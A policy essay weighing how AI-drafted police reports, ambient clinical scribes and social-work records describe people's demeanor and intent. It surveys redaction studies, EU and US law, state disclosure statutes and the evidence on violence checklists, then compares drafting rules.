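A 2022 California law tries to keep racial bias out of criminal charging by requiring prosecutors to make an initial decision from a version of the police report that hides names, skin color, and mentions of race or ethnicity. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood built a program called bc2 to redact reports this way and tested it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). The program also hides locations and some other physical details, such as hairstyle. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In tests on real reports, it fully removed the information that the law covers from 96.7 percent of narratives.

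The researchers then tested how well software could still predict whether the arrested person was non-White. They used a language model to score racial clues in 1,445 reports and made predictions from different sets of those clues. The results below show how often, given one report about a non-White person and one about a White person from the same county, the software would rank the first as more likely to be about a non-White person. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

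| Information available | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Original report | 82% |
| What remains after the redaction that the law requires | 70% |
| What remains after bc2's redaction | 63% |
| Basic facts only, such as the county's population and the alleged offense | 53% |

After the law's redaction, the software still guesses race 17 percentage points better than it does from the basic facts alone. Using bc2 removes about 43 percent of that advantage. The test used software, and prosecutors may be better or worse at guessing race.

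Neither the law nor bc2 targets words about demeanor. Suppose an officer calls a Black man "aggressive" and a White man who did the same thing "upset". Redacting the men's race leaves both words in place, so the prosecutor gets two different accounts of the same behavior. Redaction can limit the prosecutor's own racial bias, but it can't undo a biased description by an officer or a drafting model, so race-blind charging doesn't replace a rule about what the report may contain.

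Walia and colleagues measured how predictable race was, but not whether charging decisions changed. They recently completed a randomized trial of how race-blind charging affects those decisions. Even a clear result wouldn't show how the word "aggressive" affects a prosecutor's decisions.

### What prosecutors and judges might do

None of the studies described here tested whether prosecutors or judges respond differently to "he was aggressive" than to a description of the same acts, so the medical results may not carry over. A prosecutor may discount "aggressive" after seeing it in many police reports, or may give it more weight because words such as "resisting" can matter legally. Defense lawyers can also challenge a report, whereas patients rarely get to challenge a chart before treatment.

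A plain description could make a reader judge the person more harshly than a demeanor word would. "He took one fast step toward Officer Hale with his right hand out" may sound more alarming than "he was aggressive".

A useful experiment would randomly assign prosecutors to read one of three reports based on the same video. The first would call the man aggressive, the second would only describe his movements and words, and the third would add "Officer Hale said she found him aggressive" to the second report's description. The prosecutors would then decide whether to charge him and with what. Comparing decisions between the second and third groups would show whether an opinion attributed to an officer still sways readers who have a description of the behavior. The medical experiments didn't test that either, and the choice between the behavior-only rule and the attributed-judgment rule depends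 partly on the answer.

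## What the law says about facts, opinions and inferred emotions

Police in Europe are legally required to separate facts from judgments in their records. The United States has no such general rule, but its courts attach legal consequences to some of the words that cause problems in drafts, such as "nervous" and "resisting". Recent American laws on AI-drafted police reports mostly concern disclosure, while the EU's AI Act regulates software that infers emotions.

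### Facts and assessments in European police records

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or Law Enforcement Directive, covers personal data that police and other authorities use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 7 requires member states to make these authorities distinguish, "as far as possible", data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. For example, "he stepped toward the officer" would be data based on facts, while "he was hostile" would be a personal assessment.

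Article 7 also applies when one authority sends data to another. The sender must check the quality of the data as far as practicable and, where possible, add the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete and reliable it is. If the data turns out to be wrong, the recipient must be told without delay.

Britain wrote the same duty, qualified by "so far as possible", into section 38 of its Data Protection Act 2018 and kept it after leaving the EU. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, had already recommended in 1987 that police files separate facts from opinions.

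Article 7 doesn't prescribe a format, so a force could use a separate field for assessments, a label, or a phrase such as "Officer Hale considered him hostile". British police intelligence reports carry a grade that shows whether the source knew the information directly. Ordinary incident reports have no such grade, and a sentence like "he became hostile and stepped forward" mixes an assessment with a fact.

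The directive's wording doesn't settle how to classify judgments that an AI adds to a draft. A "personal assessment" seems to require a person who made it. If a model adds "hostile" on its own, the word isn't a fact, but no officer made the assessment either. A force could reply that the officer adopts the assessment by signing the report. Even then, the report should show that the word is an assessment, and the force would find it harder to argue that this wasn't possible when the software could label the sentence as it writes.

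*The Law Enforcement Directive*, a legal paper on the directive's conceptual problems, lists distinguishing facts from opinions as one of three issues that leave the directive's practical meaning unclear. For example, it may be a fact that a witness called a man drunk, while his drunkenness is only the witness's assessment. The directive's preamble resolves part of this problem by limiting the accuracy requirement in judicial proceedings to whether someone made a statement, not whether the statement is true.

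Two evaluations from 2026 offer little help with the distinction. The board of EU data protection authorities, EDPB (2026), told the European Commission that courts had only begun to clarify the directive and that police must comply with it strictly when they use AI, but none of its general policy messages addresses Article 7. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues for the campaign group EDRi, covers five countries but concentrates on people's rights over their data, sensitive data, the legal basis for processing, and new technology.

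Police forces in England and Wales have received more direct instructions about AI, though not about wording. In August 2026, they were told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). Alex Murray, who heads the national center PoliceAI, said forces needed to slow down and make sure someone had properly assessed the systems first.

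### When a recorded opinion is inaccurate

Hospitals and social services in the EU mostly come under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has no counterpart to Article 7, but it requires personal data to be accurate, and an opinion about someone is personal data.

The EU's highest court settled that last point in *Nowak* (2017), a case under the GDPR's predecessor. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. He couldn't use data protection law to correct his wrong answers, because the script was supposed to show what he had known on the day. But the court said such data could be inaccurate if, for example, a comment failed to record what the examiner actually thought.

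That example fits AI drafting closely. Suppose a report states that Officer Hale considered Mr. Dunn hostile. If she did, the statement is accurate, even if everyone else there found him calm. If the model supplied the word and Hale never thought him hostile, the statement is false because it misreports her opinion. Dunn would then have good grounds for a correction, but he would need the original draft or Hale's admission to prove the error.

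"Mr. Dunn was hostile" is harder to classify when the record doesn't say whose opinion it is. British law defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading "as to any matter of fact". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, advises that an opinion isn't inaccurate merely because the person it describes disagrees with it or because later events prove it wrong. It also advises organizations to make clear when something is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. Dunn could argue that the unattributed sentence misleads readers by presenting an opinion as a fact.

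Under the GDPR, a person can contest a record by asking the organization to correct it. The organization normally has a month to respond, or up to three months if the request is complicated. The person can ask it to restrict its use of the data while it checks the disputed entry. If the record is incomplete, they can also add a statement, for example to explain a missed appointment. If they are still dissatisfied, they can complain to the regulator or go to court.

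People have less power over police records. If nobody can establish whether disputed data is accurate, or if police need it as evidence, the directive lets police restrict its use instead of erasing it. The preamble adds that the right to correction shouldn't affect the content of witness testimony. Police can also limit what people see, and people can't dispute wording they don't know about. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues found that all five countries they studied restricted people's rights more broadly than the directive allows, in some cases by excluding whole categories of data. They did most of the research in 2023 and 2024, so some of those rules may have changed.

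The HIPAA privacy rules give American patients the right to request changes to their medical records. The provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient may then file a statement of disagreement, which the provider must include, in full or in summary, whenever it later discloses the disputed information. Federal law gives people no comparable right to amend a local police report.

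### Software that infers emotions or intentions

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The definition can therefore cover a system that infers what someone intends as well as one that labels them "angry", but only if the system bases this on the person's body, voice or movements.

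The Act's preamble makes a distinction close to the one between observation and characterization. Detecting a frown, a hand movement, a raised voice or a whisper doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines add that inferring emotion from written text falls outside the definition, because text isn't biometric data.

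For a drafting tool, the likely results are as follows.

| Sentence in the draft | What the system based it on | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| "He frowned." | Video | No |
| "He raised his voice." | Sound | No |
| "He was angry." | His face or tone of voice | Probably |
| "He was trying to hit her." | His movements on video | Probably |
| "He was angry." | A transcript or typed notes | Probably not |

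A vendor could thus avoid the definition by giving the model only a transcript, even though a transcript contains less evidence of anger than the recording does. The Act is therefore a poor guide to which guesses are reliable. Having another program process the audio first probably wouldn't avoid the definition. If that program labels a speaker's tone "angry" and a language model copies the label into the report, the system as a whole has still inferred an emotion from a voice.

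Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not mention intentions. Unless the exception applied, a school could not use software that analyzes video of a fight and reports that a pupil was angry. In a clinic, the ban would mainly protect staff. An ambient scribe records the doctor as well as the patient, and it could break the law if it inferred from the doctor's voice that the doctor was irritated. The ban generally does not cover patients or people under arrest. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

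Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, so the provider must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

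The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes lie detectors and tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, but not report writing itself. A tool that only describes behavior might therefore not count as high-risk, but one that also infers anger from voices probably would.

### "He seemed angry" in an American court

Rule 701 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence governs opinions from non-expert witnesses. The opinion must be rationally based on what the witness perceived, it must help the court understand the testimony or decide a disputed fact, and it can't depend on specialized knowledge. Many state rules are similar.

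Courts usually let a witness say that someone "seemed angry," because most people can't describe a face and a tone of voice in enough detail to convey what they noticed. The other side can then ask what the person did to give that impression. Opinions about what the person meant to do draw more objections, since a witness can't perceive an intention.

A language model isn't a witness and can't answer questions about what it perceived. If Hale testifies that Dunn seemed angry, her opinion has to be based on her own perception of him. If she took the word from a draft she read that evening, her opinion arguably fails the rule. But the defense would first have to discover where the word came from, and by then Hale might sincerely remember Dunn as angry.

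Most criminal cases never reach cross-examination. Ferguson, in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, writes that more than 95 percent of American criminal cases are resolved through plea bargaining, and that in many minor cases the police report is the basis for charging, detention before trial, sentencing and even revoking probation. Rule 701 does little to limit a report's description of demeanor when a prosecutor reads it but no witness has to defend it in court.

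### Why "nervous" and "resisting" matter

Police can briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion of a crime, based on specific facts they can put into words. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), William Wardlow was standing in a Chicago neighborhood known for drug dealing, holding an opaque bag. He looked at a group of police cars and ran. Officers caught him and found a gun. The Supreme Court upheld the stop 5–4, noting that "nervous, evasive behavior" is relevant to whether suspicion is reasonable.

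The word "nervous" can therefore help to justify a stop. Courts judge a stop by what the officer knew when making it, so a word that a model adds to the report that evening shouldn't count. But a judge who reads the word in a signed report will assume that the officer noticed nervousness at the time.

Wardlow's running, which officers observed directly, mattered much more than his nervousness. Courts often give little weight to nervousness alone. In *United States v. Wood* (1997), a federal appeals court noted that many innocent people are nervous around police. The four justices who disagreed in *Wardlow* argued similarly that an innocent person, particularly a member of a minority group in a high-crime area, may run from police because contact with them seems dangerous.

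*Graham v. Connor* (1989), which sets the test for whether police used excessive force, began when police misread a man's behavior. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on and hurried into a shop for orange juice. He saw a long line and hurried back out to his friend's car. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car. Another officer dismissed the friend's explanation and decided Graham was drunk. By the time police learned that nothing had happened at the shop, Graham had a broken foot, cuts on his wrists and an injured shoulder.

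The Supreme Court ruled that force must be objectively reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene. Courts consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person was "actively resisting arrest" or trying to flee. Several appeals courts treat going limp or failing to obey an order as passive resistance, which justifies less force. A draft that says only "he resisted" doesn't show whether the resistance was active or passive, and a reader may assume it was active, which favors the officer.

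Courts also have a reason to want some judgments on record, because the officer's perspective matters legally. Hale's belief that Dunn was reaching for her gun would be relevant to whether her response was reasonable, even if he was only losing his balance. Her belief wouldn't be enough by itself, because the court would ask whether a reasonable officer could have shared it. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must look at the whole encounter, not only the moment of threat. A report that starts with the suspect's lunge may therefore omit facts that the court needs.

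### State laws on AI-drafted police reports

Stateline reported in June 2026 that "at least two" states, California and Utah, regulate generative AI in police report writing. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on May 7, 2025, and California's *Penal Code section 13663* took effect on January 1, 2026. Their texts compare as follows.

| | California | Utah |
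|---|---|---|
| Notice to readers | Report must disclose AI use and name each program | Report must disclose AI-generated content |
| Signature or certification | Officer verifies that the facts are true and correct | Author certifies having reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First AI draft | Agency keeps it as long as the final report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Shows who used the AI and any footage it used | No requirement |
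| Wording about demeanor or intent | No requirement | No requirement |

Neither law regulates how a report may describe a person. In California, an officer verifies that "the facts" are correct, but it is unclear from the statute whether "he was hostile" counts as a fact. An officer could sign in good faith after checking the times, names and quotations but not the model's adjectives.

California's retention rule is the most useful part of the law for tracing where a word came from. By comparing the AI draft with the final report, a defense lawyer could see whether the model or the officer wrote "hostile". But the draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so if the model wrote "calm" and the officer changed it to "hostile", the lawyer couldn't present "calm" as something the officer had said earlier.

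A tool that discards its draft, as Draft One does when the officer closes the window, doesn't meet the California requirement unless the agency saves a copy some other way. The EFF says it is unclear whether such products also break older laws on keeping public records. It calls California's law a good first step and suggests that states may need to consider banning AI-written reports altogether.

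California's law may also not cover some AI-written reports. Its definition applies to systems that draft from body-worn or in-car camera recordings and to systems that rework an officer's dictated report. An officer who types a few facts into a chatbot to produce a report could argue that the law doesn't apply. Utah's law would cover that report because it applies to any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI.

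Elsewhere, disclosure often depends on local policy. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, switched off their software's default disclosures, according to an investigation that Ferguson cites. Some police chiefs didn't know which reports AI had drafted, because officers had pasted the text into reports they presented as their own. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) describes a broader AI law in Texas. It requires agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, but someone whose words end up in an AI-drafted report has usually interacted only with the officer.

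Most newer proposals also focus on disclosure. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police agencies to publish their AI policies. According to FastDemocracy's page on the bill (2026), it passed the state Senate 28 to 0 in February, but the House returned it in March and the Senate filed it. The page doesn't show the bill becoming law. The Policing Project's *Police Disclosure of AI*, a model law for other states, would require agencies to disclose AI use in reports, list the AI tools they use in investigations and publish a policy on them. In New York, lawmakers were still weighing how much oversight police AI needs on November 30, 2026, according to *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (Wooten, 2026).

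Prosecutors and courts can act without a new law. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes felonies in the Phoenix area, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives. A court commissioner had found too little information about AI's role in two cases, including a domestic violence arrest, according to *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026). From the disclosure language the office proposed, a judge would learn that AI helped write the report, but not whether AI chose a word such as "aggressive".

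### What AI providers allow

The companies that supply the underlying models have their own rules, and some are stricter than the law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This closely follows the EU ban, but it applies to customers everywhere and isn't limited to biometric data. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits customers from building systems that infer people's emotions, with a similar exception, and isn't limited to workplaces and schools.

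Neither policy makes clear whether an occasional "he was upset" in a police report counts as inferring emotion. A vendor could argue that its product writes reports and that any emotion words are incidental. That argument would be weaker if the vendor had instructed the model to describe each person's demeanor.

In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its face analysis service meant to infer emotional states, citing a lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and how well such inferences generalize.

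Provider terms are contracts, so the person in the record usually can't enforce them. That person may not know which company's model wrote the draft. California's notice has to identify the AI program, but an agency might comply by naming the report-writing product rather than the language model inside it.

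## Choosing a rule for each kind of record

The law mostly leaves agencies to decide how an AI-drafted record may describe a person. A rule that works for a traffic stop report could ruin a psychiatrist's note, so the choice depends on what readers need from the record and what each rule would leave out.

### Letting the model characterize people

Letting a model characterize people freely produces the shortest drafts. "He was agitated" takes three words, which may help a doctor with ten charts to read before a shift. A model can also turn everyday speech into professional vocabulary. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) held a focus group with eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had tried an ambient scribe on people trained to play patients. One psychiatrist had asked whether a patient could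 hear any voices, and was pleased that the draft read "denied auditory hallucinations". A single model might also use words like "hostile" more consistently than hundreds of officers who each understand them differently.

But a model that too readily labels speech in one dialect as angry will do so in every report the agency files. A psychiatrist in the same group described a draft that recorded a patient's affect (the emotion their face, voice and movements seemed to express) as "euphoric" when it wasn't. The psychiatrist had been in the room and could catch the error, but a later reader couldn't, and nobody could explain what the word was based on.

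The drafts may not be easier to read either. In the study of 80 police reports that the ACLU described, the AI-assisted reports used longer words and scored worse on readability. The reviewers, 92 senior officers with an average of 22 years' experience in approving reports, also rated them as less accurate, without knowing which reports involved AI. The difference was about as large as a drop from the 50th to the 36th percentile. The officers hadn't seen the incidents, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed.

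In any consequential record, saving a few words does not justify letting an AI characterize demeanor and intent freely, because doing so adds judgments that no witness made.

### Recording only behavior

The behavior-only rule lets readers draw their own conclusions. If an officer reports that a man took one fast step forward with his right hand out, a prosecutor may read that as an attack and a defense lawyer as a stumble. The man can dispute the step, and someone with the footage can check it. The rule also leaves the least room for prejudice when behavior is ambiguous, which is when a writer's expectations matter most.

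Recording only observable behavior works badly when readers need the observer's judgment. In a mental state examination, a psychiatrist describes how a patient presents during an interview, including appearance, behavior, speech, mood, affect, thinking, memory and insight into the illness. Mood is usually what the patient reports feeling, so a draft can quote it, but affect is the psychiatrist's impression. Bokhari and colleagues point out that psychiatrists depend heavily on conversation and nonverbal cues, while other doctors can get more from physical examinations and tests.

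Suppose a psychiatrist finds a woman's affect flat. A behavior-only note could record that she gave one-word answers and that her face didn't move when she talked about her son's death. Those details are useful, and many notes lack them. But the next psychiatrist also wants to know whether the first one thought this was unusual and whether it had changed since last week, which can't be learned from a list of movements.

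Audio-only scribes can make clinicians more observant while leaving what they observe out of the draft. In the Dubai study, a person playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept picking at a dress, and psychiatrists noticed it sooner when they weren't typing. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, physicians reported paying closer attention to facial expressions and signs of physical distress, but the scribes often missed what nobody said aloud.

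One Dubai psychiatrist dealt with this by telling the patient, "I can see that you're fidgeting", so that the scribe would record it. But a frightened or paranoid patient may not want to hear their behavior described aloud. The psychiatrist could dictate the same sentence after the patient leaves. Until then, the draft should leave the entry for affect blank. The Dubai scribe similarly marked topics that nobody had discussed as "not done".

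Police reports raise the same difficulty when an officer uses force, because the officer's belief matters legally. A behavior-only draft can quote Officer Hale saying she thought Mr. Dunn was reaching for her gun. But if the draft is based only on body-camera footage, it may have no such statement to quote, because she may never have said it aloud.

### When the recording outranks the worker

A social-work trial in South Korea illustrates a less obvious drawback. For *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues built an AI scribe called Care Fish and gave it to four social workers for two weeks. The workers used it on home visits to older adults, and the records from these visits help determine who is eligible for services. They found it efficient. It brought up information they had missed during interviews, and they corrected its errors when they entered the text into their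 usual system.

The scribe also changed what counted as evidence. Its drafts cited the recording, and workers began to compare their own observations with those citations. Joung and colleagues concluded that the recording had gained a kind of authority, which reinforced an existing tendency to rank institutional sources above what workers saw and what clients said. Clients and workers also spoke differently because they expected the device to record them.

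A two-week trial with four people can't establish how common this is, and it didn't test a behavior-only rule, but it suggests how such a rule could go wrong. For example, an older man might say he is eating well while his social worker sees that his refrigerator is empty and his trousers no longer fit. Both details are observations, but if the tool has only audio, its draft will include "I'm eating well" and nothing to contradict it. A worker who has come to trust citations may hesitate to add the empty refrigerator because that detail has no citation.

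The change in how people spoke fits earlier research. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a study of AI recording in pediatric emergency care, cites a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behavior in front of a video camera, but less often than in front of a human observer. A recording can therefore confirm that a parent spoke calmly during a visit, but it can't show how the parent speaks on other days.

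An agency that adopts the behavior-only rule should give workers a place to enter what they saw and smelled before showing them the draft, so that the record isn't limited to what the device captured.

### A violence checklist that scores "irritable"

Some hospital forms require staff to characterize patients. On the Brøset Violence Checklist, which psychiatric wards use to predict violence over the next 24 hours, staff mark six items as present or absent: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. A total of 0 means low risk, 1 or 2 means moderate risk, and 3 or more means high risk.

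Researchers classify the six items on *The Brøset Violence Checklist* differently. *Aligning Assessment With Intervention*, a report on one inpatient unit's safety project, calls all six observable behaviors. *Self- and Other-Directed Aggressive Behavior and Safety Measures*, a study of an Italian ward, counts only four as behaviors and classes confusion and irritability as features of the patient's mental state. The checklist's definitions support the Italian study's classification. "Boisterous" means overtly loud, for example slamming doors, which a recording could confirm. "Irritable" means easily annoyed or angered and unable to tolerate other people. Even a physical threat requires a definite intent to threaten someone.

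Despite this, the checklist predicts violence fairly well in many places. *Short-term risk assessment in the long term* (2023) reviewed 62 studies from 23 countries and combined the results of 15. The average area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen rating that came before violence would be higher than one that didn't 83 percent of the time, counting a tie as half. Guessing would score 0.5. *The predictive validity of the V-RISK-10 and BVC among involuntarily admitted patients* reports an emerging consensus that structured methods like this one work better than unaided professional judgment, though most of the research comes from forensic and prison psychiatry.

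Many high scores are still false alarms because violence is rare. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the Brøset Violence Checklist as predictor of violence*, staff rated 156 Danish forensic psychiatric patients three times a day for two years. At the standard cutoff, the checklist flagged 65.6 percent of the ratings that preceded violence and 0.3 percent of the rest, but violence followed only 37 percent of its warnings. Those figures imply that violence followed about 27 of every 10,000 ratings. The checklist would flag 18 of these, plus 30 of the other 9,973.

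The Brøset Violence Checklist did much worse in a Danish institution for offenders with intellectual disabilities. *Predictive Validity of the Brøset Violence Checklist in a Secured Institution* (Hvidhjelm and Holst, 2025) analyzed 153,262 ratings and found an AUC of 0.61. Severe violence followed only 11 percent of high scores. The scores were less informative about women, although only 10 of 102 residents were women. Staff marked irritability more often than any other item.

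Some high scores may look like false alarms because staff saw them, stepped in and prevented the violence. Low scores can also mislead staff. On the unit in *Aligning Assessment With Intervention*, 56 of 107 documented injuries involved a score of 0 or 1.

There is little evidence on whether the Brøset's errors differ by race. In the closest study, Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) examined 12,650 stays at a large Canadian psychiatric hospital. Staff there used a different checklist, the DASA, which also scores irritability and includes unwillingness to follow directions, according to Psychiatric News (2024). Patients whom staff rated as high risk but who did not become violent were more likely to be Black, Indigenous or Middle Eastern than White.

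Those racial differences shrank or lost statistical significance after adjustment for diagnosis, housing, mode of arrival and other factors. Patients brought in by police were still 2.14 times as likely to get such a rating as those who came on their own. But the adjustment doesn't rule out racial bias. If police are quicker to take a Black person to the hospital for the same behavior, part of the bias comes from that decision, and adjusting for mode of arrival hides it.

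Replacing the nurse with software doesn't solve this. In *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care*, researchers trained a program to predict aggression from the records of 17,703 patients. The program's AUC was 0.81, about the same as the Brøset's average. Its false positive rate was higher for Black and Middle Eastern patients, for men, for people in unstable housing and for those who arrived with police.

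Fixed scoring may still be better than none. Foltz and colleagues found unequal flags in a children's emergency department where social workers set the risk level themselves. They suggested a validated tool with standard scoring, and said hospitals would have to keep checking it for unequal use.

A strict behavior-only rule would make a hospital either drop its checklist or exempt it from the rule. I would let the nurse continue to assign the score and have the model describe only observable behavior.

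A single mark for "irritable" moves a patient from low to moderate risk, so the note should include the behavior behind the mark: "Nurse Ortiz scored him as irritable at 3 p.m. He had twice told another patient to stop humming." In *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist*, Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues (2006) added the nurse's overall impression of the risk to the checklist's six items. Recording that impression as its own entry lets a reader separate it from the rest of the score.

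### Naming whose judgment it is

The attributed-judgment rule applies the same idea to the whole record. A colleague who doubts that the man was agitated can ask Ortiz, and a lawyer can question Hale.

The main objection is that attribution can give a biased view official standing. Suppose Hale is quicker to see hostility in Black men. "Officer Hale found him hostile" then accurately reports her opinion, but it also puts that opinion in a signed report under her rank. A hurried prosecutor may remember "hostile" and forget that the only behavior recorded with it was a raised voice.

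The objection is serious, but leaving out Hale's opinion doesn't remove its influence on what she did. If she arrested the man partly because she found him hostile, a report without that opinion conceals one of her reasons. A supervisor with 200 of her reports could compare the behavior she calls hostile in different groups, but only if the reports mention hostility. So the case for including a perception is strongest when it affected a decision, and weak when it only adds descriptive detail.

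Attribution can also be wrong. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* found that scribes sometimes misattributed remarks by family members. If a daughter says that her father has been aggressive all week and the draft attributes this to the nurse, her complaint is recorded as a professional's finding.

A tool's questions can also suggest descriptions that a witness would not have chosen. A busy officer may click "yes" when asked whether a man was hostile. "What did you notice about his manner?" is a safer question because the officer has to supply the description.

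### Recording the officer's memory first

A perception attributed to a witness is worth little if the witness took it from the AI's draft. This problem is central to the ACLU's case against AI-drafted police reports in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024). Because later information about an event can easily alter what a person remembers, Stanley wants officers to give their account before they see any video or other evidence.

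Stanley's argument also relies on the difference between what cameras and people pick up. An officer uses all five senses and forms an impression of whether someone is "hostile or meek, frightened or bold", while video captures things the officer missed. The officer's impression and the video are two pieces of evidence. A report that a model writes from the video only summarizes the video, and reading it may alter the officer's impression.

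Officers could also use AI drafts dishonestly. Suppose an officer searched a man without good reason, and the microphone had picked up a remark about drugs that the officer never heard. If the remark appears in the draft, the officer can present it as the reason for the search.

Stanley proposes instead that officers record a spoken account, which software would transcribe and lightly tidy, and that the department keep the audio. This suits the attributed-judgment rule well, because anyone could check the recording to see whether "hostile" was the officer's word.

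Officers might object that an early account will contain honest mistakes, which a defense lawyer will use against them. A department can let them add a dated supplement after watching the video, so readers see both the first memory and the correction. The ACLU has since called the contamination of memory "not even theoretically solvable". Recording the account first doesn't stop a later draft from changing what the officer remembers at trial, but it preserves what the officer remembered beforehand.

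The early account may be biased too. Recording it first establishes that the perception was the officer's own, not that it was right.

### What writing does for the writer

Ferguson, the law professor who studies AI-drafted police reports, contrasts two views of what a report is for. The narrow view is that it passes information to the people who handle the case, and the broader view is that it also holds police accountable. As Stanley summarizes part of that argument, having to write down their reasons for a stop or search reminds officers of the limits on their power, and supervisors who read those reasons can spot officers who don't know the limits.

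The choice between the rules depends partly on whether a report only passes on information or whether writing it is also a discipline for the officer. If it only passes on information, a behavior-only draft from good video might be enough, with the officer adding what the camera missed. If writing is also a discipline, the officer has to compose the reasons, and a model that writes a plausible justification removes that discipline even when the justification is accurate. The second view seems more convincing for stops and force, where the officer is using power over someone and the report is often the first account that anyone checks. According to a review of Ferguson's article in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the report defines who is the victim and who is the perpetrator.

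A medical study offers some indirect evidence that writing affects thinking. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual checkups in Massachusetts, a quarter of them from visits with an ambient AI scribe. GPT-4o scored the psychiatric symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas. Notes from visits with a scribe scored higher in every area. For negative emotions, they averaged 2.05, compared with 1.57 for notes from the same period without a scribe.

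Yet clinicians responded to depression less often in the AI-scribed visits. They recorded a depression diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or made a mental health referral in 14 percent of those visits, compared with 17 percent of visits without a scribe. After adjustment, the odds of such a response were 17 percent lower with an AI scribe. Patients' answers to a depression questionnaire were about the same in both groups. Visits with human scribes showed no such drop in responses.

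Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, much as autopilot can erode pilots' skills. The study wasn't randomized, so the clinicians who adopted scribes may have differed in other ways. Most of the gap was in diagnosis codes, while differences in prescriptions and referrals were small and could be due to chance. Still, a longer note with more symptoms doesn't prove that a clinician has weighed them. Psychiatrists who must choose the word for a patient's affect themselves at least have to think about it.

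### Praise needs the same rule

If an agency restricts only negative words, writers can still use "cooperative" unequally, and its absence from a person's record may count against them.

Suppose officers stop 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 900 in each group do everything the officers ask. The officers' records describe 80 percent of those 900 as "cooperative" in one group and 50 percent in the other, and never use the word for the remaining 100 in either group.

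| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who did what officers asked | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, called "cooperative" | 720 | 450 |
| Of these, not called "cooperative" | 180 | 450 |
| People who did not do what officers asked | 100 | 100 |
| Share of reports without the word that concern someone who did not do what officers asked | 36% | 18% |

A prosecutor who treats the missing word as a warning sign will wrongly suspect 450 people in Group B and 180 in Group A. No report contains a negative adjective, so a search for stigmatizing language would find nothing.

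Praise in a record can help the person it describes, and a defense lawyer might not want to lose it. A description of the behavior, such as "He handed over his license when Hale asked and waited beside the car," usually helps just as much. A drafting tool should include such acts for everyone, or the writer's preferences will still affect which facts appear in the record.

Tools may leave out favorable behavior without anyone intending it. The scribe in Dubai omitted jokes and comforting remarks, and the psychiatrists thought the omission was appropriate. But a patient's laughter at a joke may be the best evidence in the conversation that the patient isn't severely depressed.

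### Six kinds of record

These arguments support including a witness's perception in the record, attributed by name, if someone will later have to judge that perception or treat the person described on the basis of it. Otherwise, describing the behavior is enough.

An AI-written report of a police stop should describe only observable behavior. Courts want the specific facts that made the officer suspicious, and calling someone "nervous" adds little to them. The officer should still give the reason for the stop in a recorded statement, which the draft can quote. A report on the use of force should also include what the officer believed, because that belief is part of what the court must assess.

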